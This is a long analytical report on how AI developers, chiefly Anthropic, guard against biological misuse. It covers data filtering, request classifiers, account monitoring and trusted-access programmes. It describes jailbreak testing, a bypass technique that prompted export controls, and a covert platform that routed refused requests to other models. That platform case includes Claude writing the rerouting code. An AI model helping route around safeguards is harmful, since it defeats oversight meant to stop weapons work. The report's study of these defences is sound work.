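Filters often remove knowledge that scientists need. Chen and colleagues found that when they filtered too aggressively, the main losses were in ordinary chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford's models became slightly worse at biology when filtering removed their medical knowledge. In the protein study, an unfiltered model predicted the effects of viral mutations better when it was larger, and a filtered model got only about 36% of that improvement. People who study how viruses change, including vaccine designers, would want to make such predictions.

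Filtering training data is also less selective than a refusal or a classifier, because it affects every user in the same way. If a classifier blocks a virologist by mistake, the developer can adjust it within days, as Anthropic seems to have done with Opus 5.5, but no change of settings can add virology that a model never learned.

Developers of closed models could soften this in two ways. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a restricted database when it works for a trusted user, since the model can still use information in its context that it never learned in training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes training one model with separate modules for subjects such as virology and nuclear physics. The developer can switch a module off for the public and on for approved scientists.

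With a module off, their models behaved much like ones trained on filtered data, at sizes up to 5 billion parameters. They also resisted retraining better than models that had undergone unlearning, but the retraining test used only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 as many as O'Brien and colleagues used. For an open release, the developer would have to delete the module from the file, since users could otherwise switch it back on.

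Refusing to release weights at all would also have drawbacks. Open models let researchers study how a model works, and they give people outside a few large companies some control over the technology. They also help safety research. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could examine what filtering does. A biologist using an open model also doesn't risk a company blocking her questions halfway through a project.

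The case for filtering an open model's training data is strongest when the filter is narrow and the model is capable enough to be dangerous. Filtering is one of the few safeguards that remain after release, and most scientists would lose little from a narrow filter. The word search used for the *Deep Ignorance* models caught a lot of harmless material, which suggests that filters could be more precise. But a narrow filter has to cover the right subjects. Maiwald and colleagues found that leaving out some families of viruses had little effect on what a model learned about the others.

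How much a filter hinders scientists also depends on how easily they can undo it. A virologist could retrain an open protein model on the missing sequences for less than $80 and recover most of the lost capability, but an attacker could do the same. If developers find a way to make filtering much more durable, it will protect better against misuse, but the virologist will need another way to get a model trained on data from her field.

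## Classifiers that block requests and answers

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can leave the model's knowledge intact and put classifiers between the model and its users. It can retrain a classifier in weeks without changing the main model. But very few users want help with a weapon, so even with an accurate classifier, most of the people blocked will mean no harm.

### From written rules to a blocked request

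To train a classifier, Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to restrict. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the chemicals under the strictest international controls. An AI model then writes made-up requests and answers that follow or break the rules, and Anthropic trains the classifier on them, so it doesn't need real conversations about weapons.

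The classifier scores each piece of text on how likely it is to be in a restricted category. The developer chooses a cut-off, and the system flags anything that scores above it.

The first version of Anthropic's classifiers, from 2025, checked requests and answers separately. An answer can look harmless when checked without the request, so the next version checks the two together. This change more than halved the number of successful attacks by human testers but required 50% more computing power.

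To reduce computing costs, Anthropic added a first check called a probe. This simple program searches the intermediate numbers Claude produces while processing text for patterns that tend to accompany harmful content. It needs almost no extra computation because it reuses calculations Claude has already done. Only exchanges that the probe flags go to the more expensive classifier. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the first version. The probe depends on the model's internal workings, so it is less clearly an external control than other classifiers.

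The developer also decides what happens to a flagged request. With Claude Fable 5, a weaker model usually answers instead. In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until they switch back. Companies that use the API have to set up the fallback themselves. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything Fable reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

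Sending a flagged request to a weaker model is less frustrating for users than refusing it, but it is only as safe as the weaker model. Fable's flagged biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5, which scores within a few points of Claude Mythos 5 on the Virology Capabilities Test. An attacker asking questions like those on the test therefore loses little capability in the switch, and protection has to come from Opus 5's own safeguards. The fallback probably matters more for long research tasks, where Anthropic is most worried about what its strongest models can do.

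### Why most flagged conversations are harmless

A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations about biology and 10 of them are harmful. False positives are hard to avoid because almost all the conversations are harmless, so even a classifier that rarely makes mistakes would block many of them.

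Say the classifier catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- Harmful conversations caught: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Harmless conversations flagged: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one flagged conversation in 1,050 is harmful. If the developer cuts false alarms by 85% without missing more harmful conversations, about 1,500 false alarms remain, and roughly one flagged conversation in 160 is harmful. A flag is therefore very poor evidence that the person asking is dangerous, though it is reasonable grounds for sending the question to a weaker model.

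Accuracy is a bad measure here because a classifier that never flagged anything would correctly classify 99.999% of these conversations.

Moving the cut-off reduces one error and increases the other. Three settings of the same invented classifier might look like this:

| Cut-off | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged | False alarms per harmful conversation caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
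| Low | 9.9 | 0.1 | 50,000 | About 5,050 |
| Middle | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10,000 | About 1,050 |
| High | 7.0 | 3.0 | 1,000 | About 140 |

Lowering the cut-off from high to middle catches 2.5 more harmful conversations and adds 9,000 false alarms, or 3,600 for each extra harmful conversation caught. Lowering it from middle to low catches only 0.4 more and adds another 40,000 false alarms, or 100,000 for each. A developer may accept the low cut-off if it thinks one of these extra conversations could contribute to a pandemic, but probably won't if it thinks nearly all would-be attackers fail for other reasons.

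A better classifier or a second stage can reduce one type of error without increasing the other. Suppose a first check that needs little computing uses the low cut-off and passes everything it flags to a stronger classifier, which clears 98% of the harmless conversations and flags 96% of the harmful ones. The system then catches 9.5 harmful conversations with only 1,000 false alarms. The stronger classifier processes only about 5% of the traffic, which is why Anthropic's two-stage design saves so much computing.

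### The launch of Fable 5

Until 2026, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said it was no longer sure this was enough. Its models had become better at real scientific work, and it worried about well-resourced groups using them for high-risk research, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

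Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered its safeguards. That figure covers cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model as well as biology and chemistry. It is also an average across all Fable users, so it doesn't show that a biology student would have run into the safeguards constantly while a programmer might never have noticed them.

Users complained that the system blocked basic questions. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* quotes one observer's joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". The article also reports that some sessions stopped mid-task.

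Anthropic has defended launching Fable with a very broad classifier because the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. It expected many false positives, but thought that misuse of Fable in biology could be catastrophic. The launch let people in other fields use the model in the meantime.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, largely accepts this argument. He thinks users who complained were comparing Fable with an unrestricted model that Anthropic was never going to release to them, when the realistic alternative was to use Opus for everything. But he calls the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad and thinks the classifiers stopped far more harmless requests than they needed to.

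The timing supports Anthropic's decision to launch without waiting for its improved classifier, which arrived about two months later. Waiting would have denied users outside biology about two months of access, while biologists could still use Opus, as they had before. The argument gets weaker the longer the restrictions last, because the benefit of an early launch is temporary and the restrictions continue to hinder researchers.

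Telling users about each fallback probably made the blocking broader too. For a different category, requests that could help rivals build advanced AI models, Anthropic had first planned to make Fable less effective without telling the user. It dropped the plan within 48 hours, after an outcry. The company explained that hidden safeguards can be narrower because attackers can't probe them to learn what triggers them, while visible ones need a wider margin. Mowshowitz thought this reasoning was sound but the plan unacceptable, since users would suspect sabotage whenever an answer looked odd. He seems right, and the case for visible blocking is even stronger in biology, because a scientist who unknowingly received a deliberately weakened analysis might act on it.

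Anthropic also had to withdraw Fable 5 for part of June, after a technique for getting past its safeguards prompted US export controls. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) reports that a new classifier blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases.

### The August update

In early August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. The company had rewritten the constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable could now answer most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and do more for doctors and nurses.

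Fable 5 still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it remained unusable for professional biology research or drug development. Fable 5.1 kept the same biology safeguards in September. On its help page, Anthropic still advises professional biologists against using any Fable model, including the current Fable 5.2, and points to future access programmes. Claude Opus 5.5 also overblocked, refusing many of *BioTIER*'s open questions in October.

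Anthropic didn't publish the starting rate behind the 85% figure, so nobody outside the company can calculate how many harmless requests the system still blocks. It also didn't say whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests. It checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but gave no number. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, but the company also moved the boundary to allow more, which probably lets through slightly more harmful content. The added risk is probably small, though, because help with reading a blood test is of little use to someone making a weapon.

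Anthropic's way of counting false positives also makes the restrictions look milder than they are for scientists. The company counts a flag as a false positive only if its rules allow the flagged content. Its rules restrict virology, so when the classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's harmless question, Anthropic counts the block as correct. Biology can therefore be among the categories with the company's lowest false-positive rates, as the help page says it was in September, while Fable remains unsuitable for biologists.

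Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before Fable produces any output, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It doesn't charge for such blocks in cybersecurity, where false positives are more common. A virologist who pays by use may therefore be charged for a question that Fable didn't answer.

### How developers test classifiers

The simplest test is to run a classifier on a set of requests that people have already labelled harmful or harmless. Anthropic tested its first classifiers this way with attempted *jailbreaks*, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. It reported that 86% of the attempts worked on an unprotected Claude model and 4.4% on a protected one. This test measures resistance only to the kinds of attack in the test set, and attackers can invent others.

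For that reason developers also pay people to attack the system. The most serious flaw they can find is a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different questions, because someone making a weapon would need many questions answered. Participants in a public challenge, or bug bounty, found one universal jailbreak against the first classifiers. Testers made 198,000 attempts against the next version over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

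That is good evidence that casual attackers will fail, but weaker evidence about a determined group, which could spend more than 1,700 hours on the problem and would keep its discoveries to itself. Some of the jailbreaks Anthropic studied also made the model much worse at science, lowering its score on a test of graduate-level questions from 74% to as low as 32%. An attacker who gets past a classifier may therefore have a less useful assistant, but the drop varied a lot between methods, and Anthropic expects attackers to find methods that weaken the model less.

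Anthropic also advertised that bug-bounty testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing Fable 5. It reported this under cybersecurity, so the result shouldn't be taken as evidence about the biology classifier. The UK AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test period.

Developers can measure false positives fairly easily on real traffic, because almost every conversation is harmless and the share a classifier flags is therefore close to its false-positive rate. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's next-generation system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the first version, which had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. But the company had earlier said this increase was not statistically significant, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

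False negatives on real traffic are far harder to measure. In the invented example, the middle cut-off misses an average of half a harmful conversation per million. Finding these misses would require searching the roughly 990,000 conversations of every million that the classifier passed. Published detection rates therefore nearly always come from test sets, and their reliability depends on how well the developer has guessed what real attackers will write.

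| Published result | First classifiers (2025) | Next generation | Fable 5's biology classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attack | 4.4% of test jailbreaks succeeded | One serious weakness in 198,000 attempts | No figure in the launch or August posts |
| Universal jailbreaks found | One | None | No biology result in either post |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% | 85% fewer fallbacks, from an unstated rate |
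| Added computing | 23.7% | About 1% | No figure in either post |

The best results in the table come from systems that restricted much less than Fable's does. A classifier that targets only weapons-related questions can have a false-positive rate of 0.05%, but that is very weak evidence of how well a classifier would perform if it also had to separate medicine from virology.

Outside tests such as *BioTIER* and *BioSecBench-Refusal* show how other companies' services treat a fixed set of prompts. They don't show what rules the classifiers follow or how often they block ordinary users, which outsiders can't measure. A proper comparison of OpenAI, Google and xAI with Anthropic would require each company's false-positive rate on real biology traffic and its detection rate on a shared set of test prompts.

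### The nuclear classifier

A private company can't easily write rules about nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Anthropic therefore worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile. The agency's staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that let it share the list with the company.

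Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and announced it in August 2025. Privacy rules prevented the company from showing the agency real conversations, so the two tested the classifier on made-up prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

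Those three figures are consistent only if about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, whereas hardly any conversations are in real use. At that proportion, the test probably included only about 80 harmless prompts. A classifier that gets all 80 right could still have an actual false-positive rate of up to about 3.6%, or 36,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. The test was therefore too small to support Anthropic's suggestion that the system would not flag legitimate discussions.

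The classifier soon produced false alarms in real use. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that only discussed those events. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second tool that summarises groups of flagged conversations, which gave enough context to show that they were about current events. The classifier also flagged harmful prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. This was a small but useful check, because the testers weren't writing prompts to suit the classifier.

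The tool covered in Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) sorts conversations, not people. It would pass a spy who asked only about reactors, and it might flag a historian who asked detailed questions about early bomb designs. The article is therefore inaccurate in saying the tool can tell a scientist asking about reactors from a spy after weapons secrets.

Anthropic first tested the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic, and offered to share the approach with other developers. The collaboration is a good model for subjects where a government knows much more than any company about what is dangerous. It is harder to copy in biology, where much of the worrying knowledge is in published papers that scientists use every day.

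### Conversations that no classifier checked

A classifier can only block traffic that passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. Anthropic disclosed the failure in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody saw a record of what the classifiers would have caught.

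Outside vendors had hired these contractors, and many of the vendors had no screening that could have stopped someone seeking help with a known type of weapon. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations were potentially dual-use.

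The search makes serious misuse on those platforms unlikely, but it relied on another AI model to pick out the transcripts, and that model can also miss things. For nearly a year, the published figures on how well Anthropic's classifiers resisted attack did not apply to a group of users as large as the population of a small city. Anthropic concluded that other gaps it doesn't know about are now more likely.

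A few contractors found a second way around the classifiers by exploiting a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's programming interface. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biology classifiers blocking requests. Anthropic closed this route the day it learned of it.

Someone who stole the model's weights would bypass the classifiers. In its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of accessing the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not believe that any state was prioritizing this.

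## Monitoring accounts and investigating misuse

A classifier checks one conversation at a time, so it can miss misuse that someone spreads over many conversations or accounts. The developer monitors for these larger patterns by keeping records for a limited time, searching across them, and combining what people ask with account details, such as login locations and connections shared with banned accounts.

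Monitoring can catch misuse that a classifier misses, but often only after the model has already helped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a conventional weapons case in which a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the group hid what the software was for, and no single session revealed the whole project. Anthropic found the group through an investigation and banned its accounts. By then the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built a simulation tool that works without Claude.

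Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how the company investigates misuse. Leads come from automated tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators work out what someone did and, where the evidence allows, who they are. The company then bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its classifiers, and sometimes shares them with governments and other companies.

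Investigation also makes classifier flags more useful. If only about one in a thousand flagged conversations is harmful, a developer can't reasonably ban people for a single flag. An investigator can check whether the same account has made a dozen related requests, or whether the work is happening somewhere that raises concern.

### Five biology cases

Anthropic published its threat report on 10 September 2026. It covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of this kind about its own products.

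In all five cases, people got around the controls that block access to Claude from certain countries. None of them used Fable or Mythos. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries, and doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

| Research | What drew attention | What the classifier did | Model | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful | A blocked request for help with a grant application | Blocked every exchange about the application | Not named | Bans in May 2026, and warnings to other AI companies and governments |
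| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Not stated | Kept the work off stronger models | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, from the weakest class | Ban |
| How pox viruses evade immunity | Not stated | Allowed it | Opus 5 | Ban |
| Designing molecules based on venoms | Not stated | Largely allowed it, by design | Not named | Ban in May 2026 for using Claude from an unsupported region |
| Redesigning toxins | Not stated | Largely allowed it, by design | Not named | Ban in May 2026 for the same reason |

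The mosquito-borne virus case is the best argument for monitoring. The classifier had already blocked the grant application, but Anthropic investigated because the work was planned for a military research institute. It discovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models and sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Without the investigation, Anthropic would have had a record of some blocked requests but would not have known about the platform.

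The same case shows that a ban can achieve little. The operator regained access within days and was developing the platform under new identities within weeks. Claude wrote much of the code for sending biology requests to more permissive models, after the operator presented this as a fix for excessive refusals. The platform's users also continued to use Claude, which helped edit write-ups of the virus research. Anthropic says it is still banning accounts connected to the platform as it finds them.

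In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on the stronger models limited the researcher to two weaker models for this work. Anthropic describes their help as mainly clerical, but that seems to understate it, because they also contributed ideas for studies and their design. Neither model could do expert-level biology, so a stronger one would probably have helped more.

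The pox virus case involved a much stronger model, Opus 5. A reseller's account was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had the model draft an entire grant application, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifier allowed the work because the proposal was about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. The drafting took about an hour, so an investigation that takes days could not have prevented it.

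The venom and toxin researchers were mostly trying to develop medicines, such as new painkillers. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these researchers were doing advanced work on new substances that don't spread from person to person. The toxin researcher asked Claude to keep the substances' identities vague in progress reports for a national research programme. The researcher may have had something to hide, but scientists also keep unpublished work vague for ordinary reasons.

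Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions". It found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential, though Anthropic didn't say how many. The search couldn't have found a lone attacker, or a group in a country where Claude is available, because it covered only institutions that Anthropic already had reason to watch.

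That limitation applies to the five published cases too. They all involve trained scientists, whereas Anthropic's CB-1 threshold and most of its classifier work concern people with only basic training. The cases can't show whether novices rarely try to make weapons with Claude, the classifiers discourage them early, or the monitoring misses them.

### Why a classifier can't identify intent

Anthropic uses the cases to argue that classifiers alone can't prevent misuse of frontier biological capabilities. An attacker can present weapons work as drug research, so a classifier strict enough to stop the attacker will also stop drug developers. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer these capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, supported by checks on accounts and institutions and by enough stored data to detect misuse.

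The first part of this argument is convincing. Anthropic couldn't tell what the scientists intended even after its investigations, when it had far more information than a classifier has. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (Volz) reports that Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that "what we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised".

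Some kinds of dual-use biology may not need a trusted-user programme, because the worst outcomes differ so much. Help with a new toxin could lead to deaths but not to a pandemic. An AI developer could reasonably restrict help with research on dangerous viruses to trusted users and leave help with most toxin research open, accepting some risk so that drug developers can work.

Anthropic's historical example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, also shows a weakness in vetting individuals. The programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Many would have passed an interview about their intentions by answering honestly. Vetting would have had to examine the institution and its funders, which is much harder from outside a secretive state.

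### How outside experts read the cases

Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence, saw the report before publication and told the New York Times that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. He wants only trusted researchers to have access to models this capable in biology. Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who also saw the report early, told Volz that it was real-world evidence of bad actors covertly trying to use AI to build pathogens.

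Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious. He said in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) that nobody could determine from the cases what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. All the pathogens are current public health threats, and armed forces, including those of the United States, fund research on diseases that endanger their troops. To judge a project, he would want to know the researcher's publication record, the institution's affiliations and funding, and whether there was other evidence that the country had a weapons programme.

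Koblentz's reading fits the evidence better than Weber's. Weber calls the scientists weapons developers, which is more than Anthropic asserts. The New York Times headline is also exaggerated, because Anthropic's classifier allowed the pox virus application and most of the venom and toxin work. Anthropic disrupted those projects by banning accounts, after Claude had already helped.

Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic has published only summaries. Small differences in wording can change how dangerous a project sounds. Gounder, for example, describes the pox virus proposal as an attempt to make viruses better at dodging immune defences. According to Anthropic, the applicant wanted to identify the genes that help the virus dodge those defences and confirm that removing one makes the virus weaker. The withheld details would help experts decide how worried to be, but some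 of them could also help an attacker or expose an innocent scientist to harm.

Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them, but pointed out that it did both voluntarily. He told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks (*How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, 2026).

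### Bans based on where people live

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It banned the venom and toxin researchers for violating this restriction, not for their research. A scientist doing the same work in a supported country might still have an account.

An anonymous AI and biosecurity expert told Gounder that the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers seeking help that their American and European counterparts already have. That is probably the right explanation for most scientists in the blocked countries, and the results of the 30-day sweep support it. Being blocked is a considerable loss for them if Claude is as useful for research as Anthropic says.

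Regional blocks also make monitoring harder to interpret. Koblentz notes that hiding one's identity can be a sign of a weapons programme but can also be a way to reach a good research tool. Suppose 1,000 biologists use Claude from a blocked country and two of them are working on weapons. Almost all 1,000 have to conceal where they are, so concealment doesn't help an investigator find the two. In a country where Claude is available, perhaps only 1% of the innocent biologists would hide their location. If both weapons researchers also hid theirs, an investigator would have only about 12 people to check.

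The blocks still have some use, because a state weapons programme may employ many ordinary-looking scientists, and denying all of them access avoids having to identify the dangerous ones. Weber makes a version of this argument, saying it is imperative to deny the models to researchers in Russia, China and North Korea, which he says continue to develop biological weapons. But the protection depends on how well Anthropic can enforce the blocks, and the platform operator regained access within days.

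### The cost of keeping conversations

Monitoring across conversations requires a record of them. Many business customers had zero data retention, under which the developer deletes prompts and answers once it has processed them. Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models in June 2026, when it launched Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company deletes prompts and answers after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. A small group of approved staff can read flagged conversations, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter.

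Banks, law firms and healthcare companies objected because many operate under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and they wanted their own trained staff to review anything suspicious. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes the compromise Anthropic worked out with more than 100 customers. The records can stay in customer-controlled cloud storage, where Anthropic's automated systems search them for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons. Alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

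This system entered public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the alerts contain neither prompts nor answers, and that staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't review the conversations.

From 1 September, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention while they waited for the new system. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that effective detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time". For nearly three months, it therefore served these customers without a safeguard it considered necessary, although it continued to check individual requests. The customers were probably low-risk, but the decision suggests that commercial pressure affected how much monitoring Anthropic required.

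OpenAI previewed a similar system in August. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company says its automated systems will look for patterns across a customer's interactions without letting staff see the content. When the systems find a risk, OpenAI will receive only the type of activity and its severity. It can use this to decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can appeal by sharing more information.

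An alert that goes only to the customer may be ignored, because the customer is sometimes the problem. The platform in the mosquito-borne virus case used a zero-retention service to hide its users' conversations, and a business like that would have little reason to act on an alert about those users. Anthropic's system therefore depends heavily on which organisations it accepts as eligible. OpenAI's version is safer in this respect because OpenAI also learns that something is wrong.

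Both systems give Anthropic's investigators less information than they had before. An alert labelled "biology, high severity" can justify suspending an account, but the investigators in the threat report learned about the military institute by reading a grant application. Under either system, they would have to ask the customer for that application.

The 30-day rule also leaves gaps. It covers only Mythos-class models. The scientists in Anthropic's report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which customers with zero-retention agreements can still use on the old terms. A research programme can also last for years, so a 30-day record may contain only a small part of it.

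### Reports from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google also investigate misuse and publish their findings. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write and automate social media posts from invented American and Chinese immigrant personas. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers hackers who use AI to find and exploit software flaws. For its Gemini models, Google lists much the same defences as Anthropic: classifiers, protections inside the model, and disabling malicious accounts.

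Cases about propaganda and hacking are weak evidence of how well either company would detect a dangerous biology project. A fake persona eventually appears on a public website, where outsiders can find it and trace its origin, but a grant application may leave no public sign for years.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also warns that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. The platform Anthropic discovered did this automatically, so no single developer could have seen all the work. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies affected, but didn't say which competitor's model received the refused requests or whether it answered them.

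### How to test monitoring

Anthropic's case studies show that its monitoring can find misuse, but the report gives no detection rate and no estimate of how much misuse the company missed. The five cases it detected could be nearly all the serious cases on the platform or a small fraction of them.

The most direct test of monitoring would be for specialists to open accounts without telling the monitoring team and spend weeks on a project that resembles weapons work but uses harmless substitutes. Anthropic has a small precedent, since its nuclear classifier flagged harmful prompts from company testers who didn't know it was running. A test of monitoring would need to last longer and include several coordinated accounts.

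The test would also need many planted cases. If investigators found 16 of 20, the detection rate would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 94%. If they found 80 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 71% to 87%. Planting 100 realistic projects would take a lot of expert time, so a developer might start with 20 and repeat the exercise every few months.

Developers could also estimate how many real cases they miss by comparing two separate searches, as ecologists do when they count animals. Suppose classifier flags lead to 20 suspicious projects, a sweep of accounts finds 15, and five appear in both. The sweep found a quarter of the flagged projects. If it also found a quarter of all projects, there are about 60, and the two searches missed about 30 of them. The true number is probably higher, because users who evade one search are likely to evade the other.

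The speed of intervention matters as much as the detection rate. A useful measure would be how much help a planted user gets before investigators step in, since the pox virus application took an hour and the bird flu researcher had weeks. Developers should also report how many banned operators return and how long finding them again takes. Developers can count only the returns they notice, so planted users should also try to come back after a ban.

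Finally, a test should count wrong decisions. Outside biologists with suitable clearance could read a random sample of investigations, including ones that ended without a ban, and judge whether the developer decided correctly. This would show how often monitoring shuts out scientists who have done nothing dangerous. Location bans need a separate count, because a developer can apply its regional rules perfectly and still exclude hundreds of harmless researchers for each dangerous one.

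## Vetting scientists for wider access

In a trusted access programme, a developer checks who someone is, where they work and what they plan to do, and then loosens its safeguards for them. This could help when a classifier can't tell the intent behind a request, but it means a software company has to decide who counts as a legitimate scientist.

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes of this kind for biology. The current versions are only a few months old, and much more is public about their conditions than about their results.

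### Applying to Anthropic's programme

Anthropic opened its Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP) in stages. In *Expanding our support for scientists* (27 August 2026), the company said it was setting up an access programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. The programme was still invite-only on 5 September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Researchers can now apply, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the less restricted twin of Fable 5.2.

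Organisations apply for access, rather than individual scientists. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes the general procedure for its verification programmes. An administrator of the organisation's account applies through a portal. If Anthropic approves, it issues a grant, which the administrator attaches to a workspace (a separate area of the account with its own members). The administrator then adds the approved users. The ordinary safeguards still apply to everyone else in the organisation.

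Some programmes also limit the number of users. If an organisation goes over its limit, all the workspaces with the grant lose access until the number comes down. A laboratory that adds two summer students without checking the limit could therefore cut off everyone's access.

Press accounts describe two kinds of grant under the LSVP. A standard grant goes to a team and must be renewed every year. A high-risk grant covers a single project, must be renewed every six months and removes the biology blocks. Anthropic doesn't use these terms on its product page, and its one-line summary of the programme mentions only "a refined set of safeguards more permissive for biology-related work". That fits the standard grant better than the high-risk one, so the complete removal of blocks is the least certain of these details.

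If the accounts are right, the shorter grant is clearly better for monitoring. An investigator who knows that a team applied to work on a malaria vaccine can notice when its questions move to something unrelated. A yearly grant to a whole team gives the investigator less to compare the questions with. But the shorter grant means more paperwork, since a four-year project would need eight high-risk grants in a row.

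### What a grant unlocks

The LSVP covers Anthropic's Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Its benefit to a scientist depends on the work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks that a model carries out on its own, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened, so access through the LSVP would have made little difference on most of these tasks.

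The situation is very different for protein designers, because Anthropic's safeguards on Fable restrict molecular design. On a test of designing new proteins that attach to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6%. Most of the benefit for protein designers may therefore come from looser safeguards rather than from the strongest model. Anthropic could give many people access to Opus with looser safeguards and only a few access to Mythos, though one test of protein design can't show whether the same holds in virology.

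Approved scientists are still monitored, because the 30-day retention rule applies to Mythos by default. Anthropic lets some cybersecurity customers keep their zero-retention agreements until its customer-controlled storage system is available, but mentions no such exception for life scientists.

### OpenAI's terms

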